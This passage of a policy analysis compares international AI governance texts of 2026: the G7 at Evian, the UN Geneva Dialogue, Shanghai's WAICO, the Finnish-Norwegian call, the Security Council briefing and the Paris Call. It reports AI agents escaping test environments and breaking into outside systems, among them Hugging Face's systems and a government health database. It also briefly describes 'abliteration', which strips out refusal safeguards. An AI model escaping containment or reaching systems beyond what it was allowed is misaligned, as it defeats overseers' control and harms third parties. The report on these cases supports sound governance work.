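Some commentators have read more into this text than it contains. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, writes that the leaders agreed to impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models, presenting this as cooperation on frontier AI. In the original, the leaders observe that research benefits from such standards, and they give the purpose as measuring the "impact on minors' safety". Tanner and colleagues describe the call as a move away from separate national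 rules towards a harmonised framework. But the leaders defer several times to national circumstances and legal frameworks, and use the word "interoperability" only about industry tools for tracing where content came from.

France had reasons to avoid a text on frontier AI. According to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026), France kept any subject off the agenda if the United States would not engage on it or would take a position the others couldn't accept. Broad governance of digital technology was one of these subjects. Macron had already moved the summit to avoid a clash with Trump's birthday celebrations, and had invited Kenya instead of South Africa after Trump threatened a boycott. A dispute over AI wording could have undone these efforts to accommodate Trump.

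The timetable also made a text on access unlikely. On 29 May, two weeks before the order to Anthropic, the G7's digital ministers had issued a declaration with AI security among its priorities. Sherpas had only five days between the order and the lunch, too little time to negotiate over a policy that Washington was still working out. This explains the lack of a text on trusted partners, but Chatham House's account better explains why France had not prepared a wider text on AI governance.

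Because the nine statements were separate, the five guest countries could choose which to support. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea all backed the call on minors, but Brazil and India did not back the growth statement. That difference is little evidence of their views on AI, since the growth statement deals mostly with trade, savings and debt. France could report that the G7 unanimously backed all nine texts without needing the guests to agree to each one.

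Macron made his strongest claim about frontier AI at the closing press conference. He said a number of democracies were working on a "platform for cooperation" to set common standards and share information about security, and that "this is exactly what we have agreed upon." Ministers were to finish the work at a meeting in September. He did not say which democracies would belong to the platform or who would lead it.

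Trump told the press the same day that the meeting was "excellent" and that the United States was leading the world on AI. No written text committed him or Macron to either Macron's platform or the American-led forum that Lehane described, so they did not have to reconcile the two. Quartz (2026) reported before the summit that OpenAI also expected voluntary commitments from technology companies, but Macron announced none in his closing remarks.

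The United States lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the ban. Macron had correctly predicted progress within weeks, but the published conditions came from a bargain between Washington and one company and gave allied governments no say in the next shutdown. Some European lawmakers took the episode as proof that America held a "kill switch".

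### Geneva: a summary by design

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In September 2024, UN members had agreed to create it, along with an independent scientific panel on AI. They negotiated the rules for both in New York, and the UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025.

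The panel has 40 members and reports once a year to the Dialogue. The resolution calls for its report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The Dialogue is where governments and others discuss international cooperation and share good practice, according to the United Nations (2026). The UN General Assembly's fourth draft of the rules limited both bodies to non-military AI.

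The drafts show that negotiators planned a summary early on and also considered a stronger text. Under a UN General Assembly (2025) draft of 24 June 2025, two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, would summarize each annual Dialogue. Two other officials would lead consultations on a separate AI governance resolution, for states to adopt before a review of the UN's digital agreement. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) explains that the fourth draft, of 17 July, replaced the request for those officials.

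No one has published an account of who wanted this change, but there were strong reasons for a summary. Two days was too short for all UN members to negotiate a text, and the United States would probably have opposed one, since Kratsios had attacked the Dialogue itself in New Delhi. A summary let the United States take part without endorsing anything.

Kratsios's office sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser several ranks below him. Tanner and colleagues report that she emphasised adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. Kratsios had brought much the same message to New Delhi. The EU also sent an official instead of a politician. Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's digital department, warned against a race to the bottom and asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline. More than 60 ministers from other countries attended.

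All 193 UN member states could attend, but fewer did, although Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 sat at the same table for the first time. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) gives 163 national delegations and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and more than 4,200 participants. Even the lower figure is almost six times the number of countries at Bletchley, and the UN could claim broader attendance than any national host had achieved.

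The scientific panel reported that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. It also reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

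The Dialogue's co-chairs had wanted more than a record of a discussion. Egriselda López of El Salvador told reporters beforehand that the process should produce tangible results, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia hoped Geneva would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", as IT-Online (2026) reported. Governments signed the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945, but they had no document to sign in Geneva.

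The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs "observed four areas of emerging convergence" in their summary. One is that AI holds great promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access. Another is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can benefit. The phrase "emerging convergence" let the co-chairs claim progress without saying which governments agreed.

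The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. CADE lists divides between countries, capacity, human rights and the protection of children among the summary's recurring themes. A finance ministry in a poor country and a safety campaigner could each find their main concern in the summary without accepting the other's ranking.

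UN Secretary-General António Guterres could go further because he spoke only for himself. He called for a global system to govern AI and for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also repeated his appeal for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue does not cover military AI. A text that needed American consent would almost certainly have included none of these proposals.

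Specialists assessed the meeting in a Brookings discussion on 23 July, under rules that kept every speaker anonymous. Several saw it as the first real chance for developing countries to shape the debate, while others found it too abstract. Participants also noted that governments had given the panel three years but had authorised only one more Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### Shanghai: one text from China, another from 29 states

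Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the first time he had done so in person, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). He gave the main speech, whereas China had sent only a vice premier to Paris. Guests included the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and Guterres. The event combined a trade fair with a diplomatic meeting on AI governance, for which China issued the chair's statement.

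Xinhua, the state news agency, published the statement in full as *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026). It appeared at 13.44 on the opening day, with three days of the conference left, so it cannot summarise what the participants discussed. Chinese officials may have consulted other governments beforehand, but no published account describes such talks.

Its fifteen points cover most of the subjects that earlier hosts had fought over:

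- **Development:** Points 1 to 5 promote innovation, the use of AI throughout the economy, open-source models, orderly data flows and cleaner energy.
- **Work:** Point 6 calls for training and for protecting workers' rights as AI changes employment.
- **Safety:** Points 7 to 10 call for keeping AI under human control, guardrails on frontier models, limits on what AI agents may decide, and international procedures for emergencies.
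- **International rules:** Points 11 to 15 support a central role for the UN, fair trade in AI, help for developing countries, compatible standards and respect for cultural differences.

The Shanghai text's safety points are firmer than anything in the New Delhi declaration. China says that the world's leading AI companies should develop the technology cautiously, put the necessary guardrails on large models and deploy frontier models safely, and that AI must always remain under human control. At Seoul in 2024, China declined to sign a ministers' statement that discussed models evading human oversight. The Shanghai text suggests that the idea of losing control was not the main obstacle then. China may have objected to the details, or preferred to express the idea in its own text.

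Chinese officials did not have to bargain over any of these points. The call for caution applies mostly to American companies, because they build most of the leading models. On trade, China asks for stable supply chains and fair competition for companies from every country, a position it could cite against American export controls. On open-source AI, it asks others to respect companies' own choices, which leaves room for Chinese developers to keep a model closed. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the Brookings discussion had noticed Chinese companies moving towards staged releases under commercial pressure.

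The wording makes the statement look more collective than it is. Several passages begin by stating what "the conference" believes, and others use "we". The first paragraph mentions official representatives from more than 100 countries and international organisations. None of them had to accept the text, and there is no list showing who supported it and who didn't.

The agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a different kind of document, because each government had to decide whether to sign it. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation at the previous year's conference. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China on 16 July 2026, the day before this year's conference opened, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China's State Council announced that representatives of 29 countries, including China, had signed,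 making those countries the organisation's founding members.

WAICO is to be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. In the chair's statement, China describes it as open to every country and says its purpose is to help developing countries build, use and govern AI. That purpose closely matches the priority governments had ranked first in the UN consultations, but the statement gives no budget and names no projects.

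WAICO's founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan. The Next Web, citing Reuters, counts ten African countries among them, about a third of the total. Participants in the Brookings discussion, who described WAICO as largely an "optics exercise", were therefore wrong to say that it had few African members. They also said it had no Western members, and press reports name no G7 country among the founders.

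The host's publicity conflated the two texts. In the last paragraph of the chair's statement, China said the signing ceremony took place "during" the conference, although it was held the day before. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reported that "participating nations" had signed the agreement, right after giving attendance as 102 countries and international organisations. A reader could easily conclude that most of those present had joined. A second report, Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), gives the correct number of founders. Like France and India, China also announced a commercial total, 20.36 billion yuan ($3 billion) in intended purchases.

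China needed to show that the new organisation was not a rival to the UN. Guterres's attendance at the signing ceremony helped, although the UN did not become a member. In the chair's statement, China supports the Geneva Dialogue and the scientific panel by name and warns that AI governance is becoming fragmented. But founding another organisation ten days after the Dialogue's first session adds to that fragmentation, however well the two bodies cooperate.

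### Two groups with members in common

Tanner and colleagues treat WAICO as part of a Chinese attempt to build alternative institutions, and discuss it alongside an American one. On 25 and 26 June, between Evian and Geneva, the State Department hosted a summit of Pax Silica, the supply chain group that India had joined in February. The United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Ten new partners, including Germany and the EU, also joined Pax Silica.

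The contrast with Geneva supports the Brookings account. Both powers collected signatures at home, for texts on subjects they had chosen. The United States was willing to sign an international statement on AI in June, but sent an adviser to the UN in July. China backed the UN in writing, but its president presented the country's plans in Shanghai.

The two blocs do not seem entirely separate. According to the Brookings participants, many Pax Silica governments wanted reassurance after the order to Anthropic that they would keep their access to American models, and several firms were turning to Chinese models or using them alongside American ones. Some governments were hedging too. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July and sent its president to Xi's opening speech the next day.

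## September 2026: the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a short appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Kazakhstan, which had joined both the American and the Chinese group that summer, also signed it, but the United States and China did not.

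Stubb and Støre needed signatures only from leaders who already shared their view, because they were not hosting a summit. So they could propose an international institution for AI even though Michael Kratsios had said in New Delhi seven months earlier that the United States totally rejected global governance.

### A dinner in Rovaniemi

Støre was looking for allies before he had a text. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported on 16 September that he was in close contact with foreign colleagues about how politicians should respond to warnings from the AI industry. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had recently spoken about the dangers, and more than 1,000 American AI workers had signed an appeal to slow development. Støre argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

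The idea of a joint text came up about a week before the launch, at a dinner in Rovaniemi, northern Finland, where European leaders were due to discuss the Arctic. According to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026), Støre and Stubb agreed there to lead the effort. A week of hectic phone calls to countries "east, west, south and north" followed. Støre also travelled to Canada to discuss the plan with Prime Minister Mark Carney, who signed the text. Støre spoke to UN Secretary-General António Guterres as well, who welcomed the plan.

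Neither author has published a list of the governments they contacted, so it is impossible to say which absentees refused and which were never asked.

The Norwegian and Finnish accounts of the launch do not mention a draft or a leak. Some version must have circulated beforehand, since leaders would hardly have signed a text they had not seen. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), published by the broadcaster NRK, links to the Norwegian government's copy, which has "final" in its file name. But a week left little time for rounds of edits, and a leaker would have had little to gain, because a government that disliked the text could decline to sign.

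Støre told the Norwegian news agency NTB that the call asked companies to have internal controls, internal inspections and the ability to stop and report dangerous development. The published text does not mention internal inspections or stopping. Støre may have been thinking of an earlier version or summarising loosely.

### What the signatories asked for

The signatories justify their demands by pointing to capable AI systems that have recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They name no company, but the description fits the incidents that Stanciuc (2026) lists in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, taking about 17,600 actions over five days. Anthropic reported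 four cases in which its Claude models had reached real outside systems during similar tests.

| Addressed to | Demand | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks | Who would make the testing mandatory, and who would choose the evaluators |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reporting of serious safety incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | What counts as a serious incident, and who would receive the reports |
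| UN member states | Start from existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could write standards, make verification possible and bring states together once a model passes a capability threshold | Where the thresholds lie, what powers the institution would have, who would pay for it and by when |

"Mandatory" is the strongest word in the call, but the signatories put it in the paragraph addressed to companies. A company can test its own models but cannot make its competitors test theirs, and the governments that signed did not promise to pass a law. The demand for independent evaluators is more of an advance. At Seoul, companies promised to assess the risks of their own models, and each could set its own thresholds. An outsider with real access could check whether a company had assessed those risks properly.

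Stubb and Støre also revived the idea of thresholds, which France had left out of the Paris statement, but did not say where to set them.

The institution is the most ambitious idea and the most cautiously worded, since a government can "explore" an institution just by holding a meeting. Støre compared the task to controlling nuclear technology, for which states agreed a non-proliferation treaty and set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out inspections. He declined to say whether the work should take place within the UN or among a smaller group of countries.

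Public summaries made this demand sound firmer than it was. In the Finnish launch release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Stubb said the signatories were encouraging UN members to act so that the world would have such institutions, omitting the original's word "explore". NRK's fact box, credited to NTB, described a body that could summon states that cross the limits, which could easily have led Norwegian readers to expect it to police governments. In the original, the thresholds concern what AI models can do, and the institution would bring states together when a model passes one.

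The signatories also say that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Governments had ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the UN's Geneva meeting in July, so this line may have made it easier for Kenya and South Africa to sign.

When NRK asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he replied, roughly, "you may well ask". He then argued that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool they had, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier.

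### Twenty countries and the Commission

According to the Finnish release, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed at launch. The published list also has 22 names. Two are Finnish, Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo, and one is Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. The list therefore covers 20 countries and the Commission.

The Dutch government published the call the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. Leaving out von der Leyen and counting Finland twice gives the same figure. Another country may instead have joined overnight, since the list was still open, but every signatory Stanciuc mentions had signed by the launch. A total of 22 countries plus the Commission would require two new signatories, or mistaking 22 names for 22 countries.

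Most signed through their head of state or government. Bahrain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers.

Eight of the EU's 27 members are on the launch list: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. All 27 members had first approved the text of the 2025 Paris statement in a written vote. Von der Leyen's signature on this call does not mean that France, Italy or Poland agree with it.

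Estonia and Latvia did not join the military AI text at A Coruña in February, possibly because they border Russia and did not want to irritate Washington. Both signed the September call without the United States, which weakens that explanation. But a text on commercial AI may have seemed less risky to them than one about armed forces.

### The governments that did not sign

Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the absentees. None of these governments gives a reason in the published accounts, but their statements and actions elsewhere offer some clues.

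The American position is the easiest to infer, because Kratsios restated it at the Security Council two days later. NTB asked Støre how such a proposal could succeed while President Trump rejected more regulation. Støre answered that one cannot begin by giving up. He added that the G7, under French leadership, was working on its own ideas, and that an agreement there would include the United States.

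In its chair's statement in Shanghai, China had called for guardrails on frontier models and for human control, so the general subject was probably not the obstacle. The obstacle might have been an outside body that verifies what models can do, but this is only a guess.

Britain and France both had plans of their own, and a government that hopes to lead the drafting of the next text has a reason not to endorse someone else's. According to Stanciuc, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. France was preparing the Security Council meeting, and seven weeks later issued the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

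Britain does not seem to have objected to working with Norway. On 12 November the two countries' AI ministers signed a non-binding statement in Oslo, which the British Cabinet Office published as *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They agreed to explore closer work between their AI institutes on security and testing, and to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce cooperation in international forums. The statement does not mention the September call.

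### The Security Council on 23 September

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate that month, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France held the Security Council's rotating presidency and used it to convene a ministerial briefing, "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the briefing.

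Four outsiders spoke before the members. According to a French official in The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, spoke first, then Altman of OpenAI, followed by Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, both by video.

Bengio, the harshest speaker, told ambassadors that AI companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He rejected their argument that competition gave them no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." Stanciuc reports that he called for governments to license frontier AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

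The executives asked for much of what Stubb and Støre had asked for. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities. He said companies should not build systems unless they have strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding systems that would let states verify what frontier models can do. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes Altman saying the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

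None of them could have signed the September call, which was open only to leaders of other countries. Their support in the chamber also committed them to little, because nobody there asked them to accept a specific rule.

The permanent members sent representatives of very different rank. The table follows another Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

| Member | Speaker | Position |
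|---|---|---|
| France | Foreign minister | Capabilities should advance no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks; states should write rules together within the UN |
| United Kingdom | Foreign secretary | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent; the benefits depend on having regulation in place |
| United States | Director of the White House science office | Rapid progress at the frontier is no reason to press pause |
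| China | Ambassador to the UN | Countries should cooperate and give equal weight to development and security |
| Russia | Deputy ambassador to the UN | People must control AI, but each state should decide on the controls, and talks should be intergovernmental and based on consensus |

France and Britain were close to the Finnish and Norwegian position, though neither had signed the call. Kratsios went further than the Chinese summary of his speech suggests. The Center on International Cooperation quotes him as warning that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

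Russia accepted the need for human control but left it to each government. It also demanded talks between governments, which would keep companies out. American and Russian officials therefore opposed the same outcome, the Americans because they wanted room for their companies and the Russians because they wanted decisions to stay with states.

China spoke through its ambassador, which is normal at the Council but a little surprising given that Xi Jinping had opened the Shanghai conference in person two months before. Beijing did not need a minister to repeat a position it had already published. The Center describes the American and Chinese positions on a global system as opposite, but it also reports that the two governments reached a narrow deal on AI incidents around the same time, so both saw some use in talking to each other about accidents.

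The accounts of the meeting mention no resolution or agreed statement. Any permanent member can veto a resolution, and a statement in the Council's name needs all fifteen members to agree. Given what Kratsios said, France would have struggled to get either. The meeting's format, like that of the co-chairs in Geneva, let the United States take part without agreeing to any text.

### How new the meeting was

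Barrot published his own account of the meeting on 30 October, in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). He had called and chaired the meeting, so he had an interest in showing that it mattered. He writes that the Council examined the implications of AI for peace and security in an unprecedented way, and that this was the first stage of an "irreversible" international effort to regulate AI.

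The Council had discussed AI several times before. Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States held the second in December 2024, according to *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. South Korea then arranged a debate for 24 September 2025, to be chaired by its president, Lee Jae Myung, who outranked the chair France provided a year later. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Bengio among the expected speakers.

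Stanciuc and the Center on International Cooperation support a narrower version of Barrot's claim. Both describe the 2026 meeting as the first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and the Center includes the possible loss of human control among those risks.

Barrot also writes that he decided to summon Altman and Amodei, while Xinhua says, more neutrally, that the speakers attended by invitation. Barrot called them because their companies' models had broken into outside systems that summer, although both companies had promised to make their models more secure. He describes the Anthropic cases as an intrusion into a single company, but Anthropic had reported four.

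He added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident. On the day of the meeting, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who had signed the call, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

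## Paris, November 2026: a call signed by governments and companies

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting on AI safety with about 50 heads of government, company executives and researchers, some in Paris and others on video. That evening his office published the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Governments and companies signed it together, which had not happened at any earlier summit. At Seoul in 2024, the companies made their promises in a separate document, and only political leaders could sign the Finnish and Norwegian call of September 2026.

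The attention to risk was a reversal for France, whose Paris statement of February 2025 had barely mentioned it. The new text's signatories want to focus on misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

### The run-up to the meeting

No draft of the Paris Call appears to be public, and no newspaper seems to have reported a leak of one. The closest thing to an advance account is Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), published three days before the meeting (*raout* is an old-fashioned French word for a society reception). It reported that Macron had invited European practitioners and researchers, along with people from industry, under the banner of "Global Tech Thinkers". By the Monday the guests included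 the heads of the leading American laboratories and a member of the American cabinet. Either France widened the guest list late or the newsletter had heard about only part of it.

Macron had already been treating AI as a security matter. Loupia (2026) reported in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* that he devoted a whole meeting of his defence council to it on 14 October. Loupia added that French companies' security obligations still depended on a cybersecurity law that the National Assembly had not debated in full session, almost two years after the EU's deadline.

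Officials almost certainly settled most of the text before the meeting, although the signatories write that "today's discussions" highlighted three areas of consensus. The text runs to several pages, some sentences have three or four qualifications, and at least six governments and ten companies had accepted it by that night.

### The three commitments

*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) gives the full text. The first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The second covers the responsibility of everyone involved in AI, according to their role. The third covers sharing information, reporting incidents and giving early warning. Under each heading, the signatories make several promises that vary widely in strength.

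| Subject | Who promises | What they promise | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | Everyone | They "are committed to establishing" it | No deadline, and nobody in charge |
| Evaluation results | Everyone | They "agree to publish" them in a standard format | Only "non-sensitive findings" |
| Safety standards | Everyone | They "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Only standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
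| Independent evaluation | Developers | They will "support" it | "Where appropriate", "as appropriate" and in line with existing practices |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | They "commit to implement" them | Only for operations "within their control" |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Policy makers | They "recognize the need" for clear law | No promise to legislate |
| Incident reporting | Everyone | They "recognize the value of strengthening" existing arrangements | No deadline, and no named recipient |
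| Whistleblowers | Policy makers | They "commit to offer" confidential channels | Only for concerns about "systemic risks" |

The promise on shutdown mechanisms is the firmest one the developers make. It covers training and internal use as well as public release. That scope matters because the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside systems, happened during tests. But companies only have to have a mechanism. The signatories do not say when anyone must use it, and they list "restrictions" as an example alongside pauses and shutdowns. The companies' promise at Seoul to hold back models that were too risky went further.

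The words "within their control" matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot shut down a copy on somebody else's computer. The developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", which strips out the internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests. They promise nothing specific about it, and add that open-weight development has benefits worth preserving. This balance suited France, which has long favoured openness, and several signatories that publish or host open models, including Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face.

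The promise to publish evaluation results could be the most useful one. If companies and government institutes reported their tests in the same format, outsiders could compare models, which is difficult now. The signatories also plan a public repository that "could encompass" the methods and results of tests in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Each signatory will presumably decide for itself which findings are sensitive.

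Policy makers want clearer liability law to protect people harmed by large-scale damage, including across borders, and to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development". This wording could appeal to both victims' groups and company lawyers, even if they want opposite laws.

### How the qualifications work

The passage on independent evaluation is the hardest to interpret because the signatories make the same promise twice at different strengths. All signatories commit to strict compliance with national safety standards, under official oversight and with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Two paragraphs later, the developers say they will support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but they limit this commitment twice in the same sentence, first with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and then with "as appropriate and consistent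 with existing practices and arrangements".

A company that lets outsiders test very little could cite the second passage and say it is following its existing practice, while a government that wants more testing could cite the first. Neither passage settles who decides what is appropriate. The word "appropriate" appears more than once in one sentence. Drafters may have added a second qualification without removing the first, but this is a guess from the style.

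The word "we" is also ambiguous because it covers both governments and companies. A government that commits to ensure compliance with safety standards presumably means that it will enforce them, while a company means that it will obey them. If no national authority has set or recognised a standard for frontier models, there is nothing to comply with. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, and the American government did not sign, so it is unclear from the text which country's standards they accepted.

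The third commitment begins firmly and then weakens. Policy makers, researchers and developers "are committed to" information sharing, reporting and early warning, and call rapid alert systems "essential". The signatories then recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements, so that companies and governments classify incidents in the same way and share timely information about serious ones, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and how much it should cover. A signatory could conclude after one meeting that a mechanism would not help without breaking the commitment.

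However, the signatories want a broad scope that includes both "AI control incidents" and "precursor signals", meaning warnings that come before any harm. They have in mind companies exchanging reports with each other and with governments. Competitors rarely tell each other about their failures, so even an informal habit of doing so would be a change.

### Softer than September, with one exception

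The signatories name the September call among the efforts they are building on. The two texts overlap enough to compare.

| Subject | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing" | Standards "across the model lifecycle", with no separate demand for tests before release |
| Outside evaluators | Enough access to assess the risks | Support for evaluation, "where appropriate" |
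| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | The value of strengthening existing arrangements |
| International body | "Explore creating an international institution" | "Exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Capability thresholds | The body would bring states together when a model passes one | None |
| Stopping a model | Nothing | Developers commit to shutdown mechanisms |

The later wording is weaker on most subjects. The clearest change is on the international body, because the earlier phrase, "explore creating", at least implied that an institution might be worth having. The exception is the ability to stop a model. Støre had described it as part of the September call, although the published text left it out, and the companies promised it in Paris seven weeks later.

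The simplest explanation for the softer wording is that the companies were now signing. In September, leaders could demand mandatory testing without the agreement of anyone who would have to undergo it. The most heavily qualified passage in the Paris text is the one addressed to developers, which is consistent with this. But this is an inference, and France may have softened the language itself to attract Britain and Japan, which had not signed in September, or to bring in the United States. Without a dated draft or a compilation text, it is impossible to say who asked for which changes. If the companies had been free to rewrite everything, they would probably also have removed the line on strict compliance.

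The signatories' list of earlier efforts includes the September call, the Hiroshima process (the G7's work on principles for AI developers), the Seoul company commitments, the Evian meeting and the Security Council briefing of 23 September. It omits the Bletchley Declaration, the New Delhi declaration and France's own Paris statement of 2025. The signatories present the list as a set of examples, so an omission is not a rejection. However, the Paris and New Delhi texts contain no agreed language on loss of control that a drafter could have used.

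### A call, a joint declaration and a declaration

France published the text in English as a "Paris Call". The French version, Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), has the single word *sécurité* in its title where the English title has "safety and security". The Prime Minister of Canada posted the text as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government left out the word "call".

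The change of title probably means nothing. The signatories refer to the text as "this declaration" in all three English versions, including the one that the Élysée titled a call. The Dutch and Canadian titles are more accurate, because a call normally asks other people to do something, and here the signatories mostly describe what they themselves will do. The text does resemble a call in being open to companies and to later signatures. The Élysée also doesn't seem to reserve the label for a particular kind of document, since on 2 December it used "call" again for an unrelated text, *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026).

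The wording itself differs in one place. In the French government's English version and the Dutch one, the signatories want urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". Canada's copy lacks "verification", which in arms control means being able to check that others are keeping their promises. The word appears nowhere else in the text, so its absence changes no commitment. Still, governments bargain over words like this, and it had appeared among the aims of the September call.

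Canada may have posted a slightly older version, from before someone added "verification" at the very end. Its page is stamped 13:40 on 9 November. If that is Ottawa time, the page went up at 19:40 in Paris, 55 minutes before the French one. But Canada edited its page at 19:28 that evening and the word was still missing, so either the staff updated only the names or nobody noticed the difference.

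### Which names were added and removed

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same companies without Sakana AI |
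| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

The Dutch government published its list at 11:48 local time on Tuesday. If Canada's list was up to date, the three extra governments appeared within about ten hours of Canada's last edit. The Dutch page dates every signature to Monday, but both governments introduce their lists with the same sentence, which suggests that France supplied it and that only the names changed overnight. Canada also noted that the statement "remains open to new endorsements and is being updated".

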